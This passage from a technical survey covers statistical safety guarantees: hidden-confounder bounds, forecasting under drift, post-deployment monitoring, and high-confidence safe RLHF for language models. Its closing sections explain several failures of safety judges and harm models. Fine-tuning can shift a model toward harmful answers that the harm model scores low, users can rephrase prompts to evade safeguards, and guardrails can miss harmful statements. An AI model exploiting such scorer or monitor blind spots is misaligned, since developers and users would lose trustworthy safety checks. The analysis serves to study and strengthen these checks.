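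At Γ = 9, however, the sharp bound of 0.47 is far below the true value of 0.65. The gap is large because the analysis has to allow for a hidden factor that identifies exactly which patients would die, and severity predicts death much less accurately. A correct Γ therefore gives a valid bound that may be very pessimistic.

The bound must also allow for sampling error. With 10,000 records, Hoeffding's margin on the sharp worst case at Γ = 2 is 0.037, which lowers the bound to 0.738. The hospital could then say that 0.738 is a 95% lower confidence bound on survival, provided that unrecorded factors changed the odds of treatment by at most a factor of 2. The analysis gives no probability that this condition holds, and collecting more records will not make it more likely to hold.

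### Looking for a policy that improves in the worst case

Kallus and Zhou's algorithm searches for the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over a baseline policy, such as treating nobody. The baseline's improvement over itself is zero regardless of the hidden factors, so the algorithm can always return the baseline, much as a Seldonian algorithm can return No Solution Found. Kallus and Zhou prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's true loss relative to the baseline is at most the estimated worst-case loss plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n. They assume that the true weights lie within the limits set by Γ.

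They tested the method on a famous case of confounding. The Women's Health Initiative examined hormone replacement therapy in an observational study and a randomized trial at the same time. In the observational study, women who took the hormones had 40–50% less coronary heart disease. In the trial, heart disease rose so much among women assigned to the hormones that the researchers stopped that part of the trial early. One common explanation is that women who chose the therapy also exercised more and ate better.

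Kallus and Zhou learned policies from 48,458 women in the observational study and evaluated them on 13,594 women in the trial. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus a fixed bonus for each treated woman to represent the therapy's other benefits. With a bonus of 0.93, standard methods produced policies that did worse in the trial than treating nobody, while the robust method found an improvement for some values of Γ. With a much larger bonus, the standard methods did better than the robust one because it still treated few women. Using trial patients makes this a stronger test than a simulation, though the bonus was invented.

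Hess and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data and gave both robust methods the true Γ. The table shows how much each learned policy gained over choosing treatments at random.

| True Γ | Standard weighting | Kallus and Zhou | Hess and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| 6 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

At Γ = 2, the standard method, which ignores the hidden confounder, worked best, so robustness reduces performance when confounding is mild. With stronger confounding, the standard method gained almost nothing.

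Their guarantee also needs a lot of data. It covers every policy in the search at once. For outcomes between −1 and 1, with Γ = 2, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 records, its margin is at least 0.48. In the severity example, the sharp worst case at Γ = 2 is only about 0.03 above current practice, and shrinking the margin to that size would take more than 2 million records.

Other recent work makes such bounds easier to compute or more robust to estimation errors. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues derive formulas for both the worst-case outcome and the worst-case improvement under the same limit on odds. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) gives bounds for survival times that can stay valid, though wider than necessary, when one of the estimated components is wrong.

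### When every decision is confounded

A patient in intensive care receives many treatments, and the same unrecorded factor can influence all of them. Namkoong and colleagues show how quickly the error grows in an example where treatment has no effect. An unrecorded factor determines whether the patient's outcome is good (1) or bad (0), each with probability 0.5. At every step, doctors treat patients who will have a good outcome slightly more often.

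They define Γ by comparing two patients with identical records, as the largest possible ratio between their odds of treatment. On this definition the severity example has a Γ of 81, because the odds are 9 in one group and 1/9 in the other. In their example with Γ = 2, doctors treat 59% of patients with a good prognosis and 41% of the others at each step. Among patients treated T times in a row, those with a good prognosis are Γ^(T/2) times as common, so the weighted estimate for "always treat" tends to

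Γ^(T/2) / (1 + Γ^(T/2)).

The true value is 0.5. The estimate is 0.59 with one decision, 0.85 with five and 0.97 with ten, however many patients the log contains.

If hidden confounders can make each decision's weight wrong by a factor of Γ, a worst-case bound has to allow for the weight of a whole trajectory of T decisions being wrong by a factor of Γ^T. Even with Γ = 1.2, that is a factor of about 27 over the 18 steps of the AI Clinician's longest trajectories. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation is almost always unreliable when hidden confounders affect every decision.

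They therefore study problems in which only one decision, at a known step, is confounded. A simple bound for this case divides positive returns by Γ and multiplies negative ones by Γ. Their bound is tighter because it also requires the hidden factor to be consistent with everything in the records. They prove that their estimate of it converges to the right value as data accumulate, but they give no margin of error for a finite sample.

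In their sepsis simulation, which runs for up to five steps, unrecorded illnesses influence whether a patient gets antibiotics on arrival. After that, the doctors follow protocols based on recorded measurements. The policies being compared either give antibiotics immediately or withhold them at first.

The autism simulation compares two treatment policies for children who speak very little. The adaptive policy starts with language therapy and adds a speech-generating device after 12 weeks if progress is slow. The other uses the device from the start. Devices are scarce, so clinicians may give them to the children they expect to benefit, based on impressions they don't write down.

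| Simulation | Conclusion | Γ in the data | Γ at which the conclusion fails | With the simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | Immediate antibiotics are better (true) | 5 | 5.6 | 1.75 |
| Autism, case I | The adaptive policy is better (false) | 2 | 2 or less | 2 or less |
| Autism, case II | The adaptive policy is better (true) | 2 | 4.2 | 2 or less |
| Autism, no confounding | The adaptive policy is better (true) | 1 | 2.78 | 1.32 |

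In case I, standard evaluation would have recommended the worse policy, and the analysis showed that a hidden factor of realistic strength could explain its apparent advantage. The data in the last row contain no confounding, yet the conclusion still fails at 2.78, so the threshold does not measure how much confounding is present.

For a decision that doctors make half of the time, a Γ of 5.6 corresponds to a 70% chance of treatment for one patient and a 30% chance for another with an identical record. This is a moderate difference, much smaller than in the severity example. Both studies also assume that hidden factors don't influence the other decisions. That may be reasonable for antibiotics on arrival, but much less so for fluid and vasopressor doses that doctors adjust around the clock. Allowing even a handful of confounded decisions leads to an optimization problem that the method can't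 solve.

Later methods handle many decisions by restricting how long a hidden factor lasts. Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, assume that each hidden factor directly affects only one treatment and the patient's next recorded state, as a brief flare-up of symptoms might. Under this assumption, they get sharp bounds without choosing any Γ, by working backward from the last stage and assuming the worst possible transition at each stage.

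These bounds can be very wide. In the severity example, survival under "treat nobody" could be anywhere from 0.425 to 0.925, because without treatment the treated half might all have died or all survived. If doctors treated half of the patients at each of five stages, the records would determine as little as 1/32 of the probability of what happens under that policy. The bounds also don't account for sampling error.

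Chronic frailty violates the assumption because it affects every stage. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) simulates doctors who know about frailty and other illnesses that the record omits. A model fitted to such records predicted the next step well, but its errors accumulated quickly over the following steps. Accurate one-step predictions are therefore weak evidence that a long-term prediction is sound.

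### Who can justify a value of Γ

Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who made the decisions. A useful question would be whether they might have been 70% likely to treat one patient and only 30% likely to treat another with the same record. The doctors are probably the best source available, but they may find such probabilities hard to state, especially for decisions based on habit or a general impression.

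Kallus and Zhou also suggest using the recorded variables to judge how much a hidden one could matter. The analyst removes one recorded variable at a time, sees how much the estimated odds of treatment change, and asks whether an unrecorded factor could matter as much. In the hormone data, the changes stayed within a factor of about 1.2, except for strongly predictive variables such as age. Kallus and Zhou judged a policy trained with Γ = 1.14 to be safe up to that level. But the most important variable may be the missing one. In the severity example, every recorded variable might change the odds by a factor below 1.5 while severity changes them by a factor of 9.

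Tuning Γ for the best results does not reliably show how strong the hidden confounding is. Hess and colleagues took data from a randomized stroke trial, removed 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, and then deleted the blood pressure variable. Removing 60% of a group changes the odds of treatment by a factor of 2.5, yet their method performed best at Γ = 24. They could tell that this value worked best only because they had the original trial to check against.

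Statisticians disagree about whether Γ needs a concrete interpretation. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) describes two camps. One considers it enough that the basic assumption might be false for some reason, while the other, which includes the economist James Heckman, wants interpretable models. The second view is more useful to a deployer, because a report that the conclusion holds up to Γ = 2.43 helps only if somebody can say whether the real influence of the hidden confounders was smaller than that.

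For the same reason, a narrow range of possible values is not reassuring by itself. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises trusting an evaluation when the range is narrow and collecting more informative data when it is wide. But an analyst can make any range narrow by picking a small enough Γ.

### Randomizing and testing

Randomization prevents this confounding. If the hospital tossed a coin to decide whether to treat each patient, severe cases would make up half of the untreated group and the estimate for "treat nobody" would tend to 0.65. Software that logs its own random choices has the same advantage. Kallus and Zhou caution that trials can still become confounded if patients don't take the assigned treatment or drop out.

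Even a small trial can reveal a large error in a big observational database. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (Liu and Xie, 2025) compares a treatment's effect in a trial with its apparent effect in observational records. In the severity example, the trial would show a gain in survival of about 0.125, while the records would show a loss of 0.215. With 50 patients in each arm, a test at the 5% level would detect this conflict more than 90% of the time. The test could easily miss weaker confounding, so a nonsignificant result does not rule out confounding. The comparison also assumes that the treatment works equally well in both populations, but trial volunteers may differ from ordinary patients.

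Records from several hospitals offer another way to test for hidden confounders. In *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) check whether differences in how hospitals choose treatments are related to differences in their patients' outcomes. If some hospitals have more severe cases than their records show, they will treat more often and also appear to get worse results. The test assumes that these differences would be unrelated without hidden confounders. If they are related, the test can't distinguish a hidden confounder from a violation of one of its assumptions.

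*Detecting Unobserved Confounders* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs only one data set. It compares two kinds of regression and treats a significant difference between them as a sign of hidden confounding. Any such test must rely on assumptions about how treatments and outcomes arise. This one could not work on the severity example, where the record contains only treatment and survival, because the hospital that assigns a harmful treatment by coin toss would produce identical data.

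## Users and patients who change: guarantees without stationarity

A hospital that chose treatments by coin toss would have no hidden confounders, but its records would still come from past patients, and a guarantee is about future ones. In their 2015 paper on policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues warned that their guarantees are "only approximate" if the process that generates the data changes. They noted that advertisers commonly retrain their policies every day for this reason.

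Suppose a website has a ten-month log. A new policy would have earned 0.30 clicks per visitor in the first month, falling by 0.01 a month as tastes shift, to 0.21 in the tenth. The current policy earns a steady 0.24. Importance weighting estimates the new policy's average over the whole log, which is 0.255, so with enough data the policy passes the safety test. But it would have been worse than the current policy in the last three months of the log, and in the eleventh month, when the website starts using it, it earns 0.20.

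If the largest weight is 10, Hoeffding's bound reaches 0.24 at about 670,000 records. With 100,000 records, the bound is about 0.22 and the test rejects the policy. With several million, the test approves the policy almost every time, so the true failure rate is close to 100% instead of 5%. More data of the same kind makes this error more likely, as it does with hidden confounders.

Using only recent records helps. The new policy's average over the last three months is 0.22, so it would fail the test. But three months contain only three tenths of the data, so the margin is about 1.8 times as wide, and the average is still 0.02 above next month's value. Daily retraining involves the same trade-off.

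### Forecasting instead of averaging

Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, used a forecast of a policy's performance instead of an average over past data. Their algorithm, SPIN, aims to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy it chooses will perform at least as well as the current one in the coming period. Like the 2015 algorithm, it sets data aside for the safety test.

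1. For each past trajectory, SPIN weights the recorded rewards to estimate what the candidate would have earned at that time.
2. It fits a curve to these estimates and extends it into the future.
3. It measures how far each estimate lies from the curve, flips the sign of each of these errors with probability one half, adds them back to the curve and repeats the forecast. Several hundred repetitions show how much the forecast could vary by chance, which gives a lower bound.
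4. It calculates an upper bound for the current policy in the same way, and switches only if the candidate's lower bound is higher. Each bound gets a failure rate of δ/2.

The third step, which statisticians call the wild bootstrap, keeps every error at its own date. This matters because weighted returns can vary much more in some periods than in others, for example when different behavior policies were running.

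In the drift example, a straight line would correctly forecast 0.20. But if the ten monthly estimates are equally noisy, the forecast for month 11 has 4.7 times the variance of the ten-month average, so the forecast needs 4.7 times as many records for the same margin. A forecast for month 16 would need 14 times as many.

Something has to replace the assumption of stationarity, because if next month could be completely different, old records would be useless. One option is to limit how much the environment can change from one trajectory to the next. Chandak and colleagues prove that such a limit allows very large changes in performance. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a total change of just 0.01 in the transition probabilities could shift a policy's performance by up to 3.8, on a scale from −20 to 20. They therefore make an assumption about performance itself.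 For every policy,

performance at time i = θ₁f₁(i) + θ₂f₂(i) + … + noise,

where the user chooses the functions f in advance, the data determine the coefficients θ, and the noise averages zero and is independent over time. Stationarity is the special case in which the only function is a constant. The assumption rules out sudden breaks, such as physical damage to a robot, and the method also excludes changes that the policy itself causes.

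The forecast can depend on which functions the analyst chooses. The proof uses sine and cosine waves, which repeat. Suppose the longest wave the website's analyst chooses lasts ten months. The fitted curve then repeats every ten months, so its forecast for month 11 equals its fitted value for month 1. With four wavelengths, the curve comes within 0.005 of all ten monthly values but forecasts 0.295, which is further from 0.20 than the plain average is. Chandak and colleagues recommend checking how well the curve fits, but that check would not reveal the problem here, because the curve fits the past very well.

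Even if the assumption holds, the proof shows only that the interval reaches its stated confidence level as the number of trajectories grows without limit. SPIN is therefore quasi-Seldonian. It also reuses test data in later runs, as Daedalus2 does.

### Slow change and false confidence

In the first experiment, SPIN recommended products to a simulated user whose interest in each product varied with the seasons. The starting policy was close to the best one for the first period. Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with an algorithm like the one from 2015, which bounds average past performance, and with a version of SPIN that had no safety test. The table shows how often each method used a policy that was worse than the starting policy, when the target was 5%. A speed of 0 means the user's interests did not change.

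| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The method that assumes no change failed most often when change was slow. Fast change makes the weighted returns vary more, which widens the intervals, so there is rarely enough evidence for the algorithm to switch. Slow change leaves the intervals narrow but centered on an outdated average. Deployers who assume a little drift does little harm may therefore face the greatest risk.

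SPIN exceeded 5% at the two higher speeds. These are averages over 1,000 settings with ten runs each, so the excess is probably not due to chance. Chandak and colleagues deliberately included settings in which the waves could not match the true trend. SPIN improved on the starting policy more than the older method did whenever the user's interests changed, but less when they didn't.

The second experiment used the insulin simulator, with a patient whose insulin sensitivity and other traits moved back and forth between two known configurations. No simple curve describes the resulting performance exactly, but SPIN's failure rate still stayed near 5%, while the older method again failed much more often when change was slow. The two methods improved performance by similar amounts on average, because the older one sometimes found better policies but also chose harmful ones, which offset the gains.

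Both simulations change in cycles, which suits a method that fits waves. In *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) argue that the kind of trend fitting SPIN builds on can be badly biased because it extrapolates from the date alone. Their estimator uses past records that share a feature with the target date. To evaluate a policy for next Saturday, it uses records from earlier Saturdays and multiplies each record's weight by 7, since Saturdays make up a seventh of the log. A reward model then adjusts for other differences between past Saturdays and the next one.

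This works well for weekly or seasonal patterns that the log already contains. The drift example has no such pattern, so the forecast would be right only if the reward model captured the decline. The method also gives no confidence bound on its estimate, so it can't replace SPIN's safety test.

### When different people arrive

A policy's average can change even if nobody's behavior does. In the first section's example, one visitor in ten never clicks on ad B, while the others click on it a third of the time. If the visitors who never click on B grow to half of all visitors, the policy that always shows B earns 0.17, while the old mixture of A and B earns 0.20. The two policies perform equally well when that group makes up 40% of visitors.

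In *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, Giguere and colleagues (2022) call this demographic shift and study its effect on fairness constraints. A program that predicts grades might have the same average error for men and women but larger errors for older applicants. If more older women apply, the average error for women rises, even though no individual's grades have become harder to predict. Their Shifty algorithms are meant to satisfy such constraints with high confidence after the shift. According to Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, in *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, who set out to reproduce the experiments with the original code, the original paper claims that the algorithms do this without losing accuracy if there is enough training data.

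If the deployer knows the new shares, they can correct for the change with another importance weight, each group's future share divided by its share in the log. For the visitors who never click on B, this weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5. The largest weight on the website then rises from 10 to 50, so Hoeffding's bound requires 25 times as many records. If the deployer knows only a range, the safety test must use the worst shares within it. If the group makes up at most 30% of visitors, B would still earn at least 0.23, compared with 0.20 for the old policy. In both cases, the log must record each person's group, and members of each group must behave as they did before.

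The second condition may fail, because populations and their circumstances often change together. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) shows how a hypothetical classifier trained on US state data from 2014 could become less accurate and less fair on data from 2018. The paper bounds how far fairness can deteriorate for a given size of shift, without assuming a particular cause. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, derive guarantees that hold across a range of population mixes, so the deployer doesn't need to know the mix in advance. Someone still has to use judgment to choose the size of the shift or the range of mixes, as with Γ in the analysis of hidden confounders.

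### Change that the policy causes

In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed a Seldonian algorithm for decisions whose effects take years to appear. For example, a bank could require that a new lending model not reduce a disadvantaged group's savings rate two years after the decision. Weber and colleagues say that the guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the data were collected. That assumption is harder to believe in this case than in advertising, because the newest complete record is already two years old.

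The guarantees also assume that a decision has the same effect whichever model makes it. This is reasonable for a single loan, but if a new model approves many more loans in one town, house prices may rise and every later loan may have a different effect. The old log contains no examples of loans made under those conditions.

*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a robot that does one task a day. It earns a reward of 8 by walking and 10 by running, but running wears out the motors and lowers all later rewards by a small percentage. On any given day, running earns more than walking. But if each run lowers later rewards by 1%, a robot that always runs earns less than 8 a day from day 24 on, and from day 48 on it has earned less in total than a robot that always walks.

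A log from a robot that mostly walked shows little wear. SPIN would estimate what running would have earned on each of those days, find a nearly flat trend and forecast that it will continue. Once the robot starts to run every day, the motors deteriorate much faster than forecast.

The 2023 method, OPEN, estimates how a policy's performance would change from one period to the next if that policy had been in use. This requires two importance weights, one for the actions that caused the change and one for the actions that earned the next reward. OPEN then fits a rule that predicts the next period's performance from the current period's, and applies it repeatedly to forecast later periods. Fitting the rule directly to noisy estimates of current performance would understate the trend, so OPEN first predicts each estimate from the previous one, which is uncorrelated with the noise in the new estimate.

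These guarantees replace stationarity with a weaker assumption, that the rule governing change stays the same. They also require that a policy's current performance be enough to predict its next performance, given which policy is running. This second assumption is plausible for motor wear, but less so for public health or political views, where two populations with the same current average may be changing in different ways.

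In four simulations (the robot, a car whose engine weakens with use, a diabetes patient and a fleet of air ambulances), OPEN generally predicted future performance better than methods that ignore change or assume it has only outside causes. When change was fast, its estimates sometimes varied widely, as expected when a method multiplies importance weights. OPEN provides no confidence bound, and its proof of convergence covers only linear rules. A deployer could use it to identify policies that will probably do damage, but not to certify that a policy is harmless.

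### How an operator would learn that a guarantee has lapsed

A lower bound of 0.26 from last year's log stays at 0.26 even if visitors behave differently this year, so the operator needs new data to find out whether the policy still beats its baseline. The new policy now chooses the actions, so the new data need no importance weights. About 185 visitors are enough, as in the first section, to confirm that B beats 0.21 if it still earns 0.30. An operator who checks every day for a year, and divides δ by 365 to account for the repeated checks, needs about 550 visitors per check.

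But a fixed baseline can mislead. If all click rates fall in August, a policy's rate may drop below 0.21 and still be better than the old policy's. Keeping a small random share of visitors on the old policy solves this problem. In the drift example, about 1,000 such visitors would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference between the new policy's 0.20 and the old one's 0.24. Hospitals may find it harder to justify giving some patients a treatment policy they believe is worse.

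Most recent work on monitoring concerns classifiers, but it carries over if the loss is defined as 1 minus the reward. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, raise an alarm when

L > U + ε,

where L is a lower bound on the average loss since deployment, U is an upper bound on the loss under normal conditions, and ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. L is a confidence sequence, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, even with constant checking.

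Since true outcomes can be hard to obtain, the method also uses predicted ones. It averages the predicted losses over many cases, then corrects this average using a small sample in which the true outcomes are known. The estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor, but good predictions tighten the bound and let the alarm sound sooner.

An average over all data since deployment reacts slowly to late changes. If ad B earns 0.30 for a year and then drops to 0.18, its average since deployment stays above 0.21 for another three years. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) instead uses only a recent window of data to test whether a decision is still adequate. After an abrupt change, it may take almost a full window length to get a window with no old data. Shorter windows therefore react faster, but they give noisier results.

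Limiting false alarms also means requiring strong evidence of harm before raising an alarm, so the absence of an alarm may only mean that there is little data. A safety test before deployment does the opposite, rejecting a new policy unless there is strong evidence that it is safe. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) continues to require evidence of safety after deployment. It uses a small number of checked outcomes to calculate an *upper* bound on the loss in a recent window, and switches to a safe fallback when the bound suggests that the loss may exceed the limit. This is closer to what a deployer who relied on the original guarantee would want, but it will sometimes abandon a good policy for lack of data.

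A hospital that judged a sepsis policy by 90-day survival, as the AI Clinician's reward did, would detect a problem at least three months late. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy falls from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until the correct labels arrive. The paper's method therefore monitors the distribution of the classifier's scores for changes. Such a change can appear immediately, but it may be harmless, and performance can also fall without one. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty in place of labels, even for models that keep updating themselves. Zhang and colleagues object that methods without labels depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the model's calibration.

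The obvious response to an alarm is to retrain the policy on newer data. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes this adaptation from "assurance renewal", which means establishing whether the earlier safety claim still applies to the changed system. Even if the retrained policy earns more clicks, it needs a new safety test, with its own δ, on data from after the change. At first there will be hardly any such data, so the operator has to fall back on an older policy, which may also perform worse than it used to.

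## Fine-tuning language models under a high-confidence safety constraint

Developers retrain language models often, and each new version needs its own evidence that it is safe to release. A language model is a policy. The prompt is the situation, the answer is the action, and the model gives every possible answer a probability. To fine-tune it, developers usually ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt, then train a second model to score answers so that its scores predict these choices. The standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

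P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model toward answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

A single score mixes helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict, since a refusal is harmless but unhelpful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore had people rank answers separately by helpfulness and by harm. They trained a model of each, then maximized average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit. Their method gives no confidence level for the result. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a confidence level by turning the procedure into a Seldonian algorithm.

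1. They train a helpfulness model and a harm model on the human comparisons. A higher harm score means a more harmful answer.
2. They split a collection of prompts into a training set and a test set of 4,000.
3. On the training prompts, they search for the language model with the highest average helpfulness for which H + K × s ≤ τ. Here H is the average harm score, s is the standard deviation of the scores, K sets a margin and τ is the user's limit on average harm.
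4. The harm model scores the candidate's answers to the test prompts. If the upper confidence bound on average harm is at most τ, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found.

The upper bound comes from the same t-test as in the advertising work. With δ = 0.1 and 4,000 prompts, it is H + 1.28 × s / √4000.

The theorem states that the algorithm returns a model with average harm above τ with probability at most δ, provided that the average score is normally distributed. This makes the algorithm quasi-Seldonian, though the approximation should be good with 4,000 prompts unless a few extreme scores dominate. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with 0 instead of τ. This makes no difference when τ = 0, but for a negative τ the test would be too lenient.)

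### Thirty trials without a rejection

The experiments used three small models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMA3.2-3B. To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with the smallest one, each on 1,000 training examples resampled from their data, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. A trial failed if the returned model's average harm score on a large separate data set was above 0, and none of the 30 failed. If the true failure rate had been 10%, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 independent trials would have been only 4%.

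But every candidate passed the safety test, so the failure rate would have been zero without it. The candidates probably passed because the search was pessimistic. K is the sum of two margins, one for the size of a training batch, multiplied by 4, and one for the size of the test set, multiplied by 2. If a batch contained 128 answers, or 32 on each of the four processors, K would be about 0.5, and the search would have to keep average harm half a standard deviation below τ. The safety test requires a margin of only a fiftieth of a standard deviation.

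The comparison with Safe RLHF used LLaMA3.2-3B and five values of τ, with one run for each. Both methods met the limit at 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method met it at −9 and −12. Safe RLHF targets the limit itself, so it can easily end up slightly over. Its users could add a margin by hand, but they would have no test of whether it was large enough.

### Fresh answers instead of importance weights

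The safety test needs no importance weights because the candidate model can answer the test prompts itself. The proof depends on the candidate doing so, since the average harm score is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's expected harm only if the candidate wrote the answers. The printed algorithm, however, takes both prompts and answers from the test set.

If the answers came from an older model, the weights would be unusable. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token multiplies the weight by another factor. If the new model made each token of a 200-token answer 10% more likely, the weight would be about 190 million.

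Generating fresh answers removes three of the assumptions that the earlier cases needed: that the logged probabilities are known, that the old and new policies overlap, and that no hidden confounder influenced the logged choices. A hospital can't do the same with a sepsis policy, because it would have to treat new patients and wait to see who survived. A harm model can score a language model's answers immediately, much as the simulator scored insulin doses, but the guarantee is then only as reliable as those scores.

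The guarantee also requires future prompts to resemble the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase them to evade detection. People who want to get around a model's safeguards look for the prompts on which it fails, so this change differs from the gradual drift of visitors' tastes.

### A harm score with no fixed zero

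The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. If one answer scores −1 and another 1, adding 10 to both doesn't change the predicted preference. But a language model whose answers averaged 0 before the shift would average 10 after it, and would fail the test at τ = 0. The comparisons also can't establish a common zero point across prompts, since people only compare answers to the same prompt.

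Dai and colleagues solved this by also asking people whether each answer was safe, meaning free of risk in all 14 categories of harm. Extra terms in their training objective push the scores of unsafe answers above 0 and those of safe answers below it. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out and used the resulting harm model for both their own method and Safe RLHF. They count answers that score above 0 as harmful, but nothing in their training objective ties 0 to the border between safe and harmful answers. Their preference data come from *BeaverTails* (2023), which also contains safety labels that a deployer could use to choose a meaningful τ.

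Safety labels don't solve the problem completely. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (*Certifiable Safe RLHF*, 2025) point out that k answers to a prompt provide k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. They construct a case with five answers in which the ten comparisons outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's harm score above 0. They also found that the Safe RLHF harm model reacted to keywords. It rated one refusal as unsafe, apparently because the refusal called the requested activity "dangerous and unethical."

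The paper's alternative is a classifier trained directly on safe and unsafe labels, which agreed with human judgments about 92% of the time. The guarantee in the paper's title is an optimization result: a large enough fixed penalty keeps average harm within a small tolerance of the limit, if training finds the best possible policy. It gives no confidence level for a model trained on limited data.

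Separating training prompts from test prompts protects against a candidate that looks safe by chance, but not against errors in the harm model, because the same model scores the candidate in both training and testing. If that model gives low scores to harmful answers that avoid certain words, training can shift the candidate toward such answers, and they will also get low scores on new prompts.

Chittepu and colleagues had a different judge, GPT-4o mini, compare answers from their method and Safe RLHF on 100 new prompts, which provides a partial check.

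| Base model | Criterion | New method better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| LLaMA3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The new method did better on both criteria, though with 100 prompts its lead on harmlessness could be due to chance. Comparing two answers also can't show how many answers were harmful, since the less harmful one may still be harmful.

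#### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A more direct approach is to have people label some of the candidate's answers and use them to measure the automated judge's errors. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, test whether a model's true failure rate is below a limit α. If the judge flags a share TPR of the bad answers and a share FPR of the good ones, a model exactly at the limit has

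share of flagged answers = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

With TPR = 0.9, FPR = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this is 14%. The test approves the model only if the share of answers the judge flags is below 14% by a margin that covers the uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

Suppose people label 1,000 answers, of which 50 are bad, and the judge labels another 10,000. By the paper's formula, a model with a true failure rate of about 2.9% then has an even chance of passing at the 95% level. If the test used only the 1,000 human labels, a model with a rate of 3.9% would have the same chance, so adding this judge's labels weakens the test, even though there are ten times as many of them. If the judge flagged only 1% of good answers, the 2.9% would rise to 4.2%, and its labels would help slightly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) combines the same two kinds of labels to estimate the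 failure rate itself.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, instead bound how often a safety judge is wrong. They restrict the fine-tuning of an existing judge so tightly that a short code, in one case just 80 bits, describes the whole change. They can then divide the allowed failure rate among all possible codes, which lets them use the same data for training and for the bound. With Hoeffding's formula and 300,000 examples, covering all 2⁸⁰ codes would widen the margin to only about one percentage point.

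On the BeaverTails data, the 95% upper bounds on the error rates of five judges were between 16.9% and 22.6%. These bounds are too high to certify that harm is rare, because even if the judge with the lowest bound flagged nothing, up to 16.9% of the answers could be harmful. Each bound also holds only while the prompts and the model that writes the answers stay the same, so a developer who fine-tunes that model needs a new bound for the judge.

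*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) checks an answer while the model is writing it. When a guardrail model flags a statement as unsafe, the system regenerates it. The paper derives a high-probability upper bound on the remaining risk, but defines risk as the same guardrail's estimate that the answer is unsafe. A harmful statement that the guardrail misses therefore passes the filter and also counts as safe in the bound.

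### Rare severe answers

Suppose the harm model is right. Of the 4,000 test answers, 3,960 score −5, and the other 40 score +20 because they are severely harmful. The average is −4.75 and the upper bound is about −4.70, so the candidate easily passes at τ = 0. At a million answers a day, it would give about 10,000 severely harmful ones. With these scores, the candidate would keep passing until about 19% of its answers were severely harmful, because the low scores of harmless answers offset the high scores of harmful ones.

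Dai and colleagues originally wanted to limit the harm score of every answer, but they limited the average score instead because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce a constraint on every possible answer.

A deployer can instead bound the share of answers above a severity threshold, which prevents this offsetting. If none of the 4,000 test answers is severe, the 90% upper bound on that share is 0.058%. This promise is much more useful, but it still allows up to about 580 severe answers per million.

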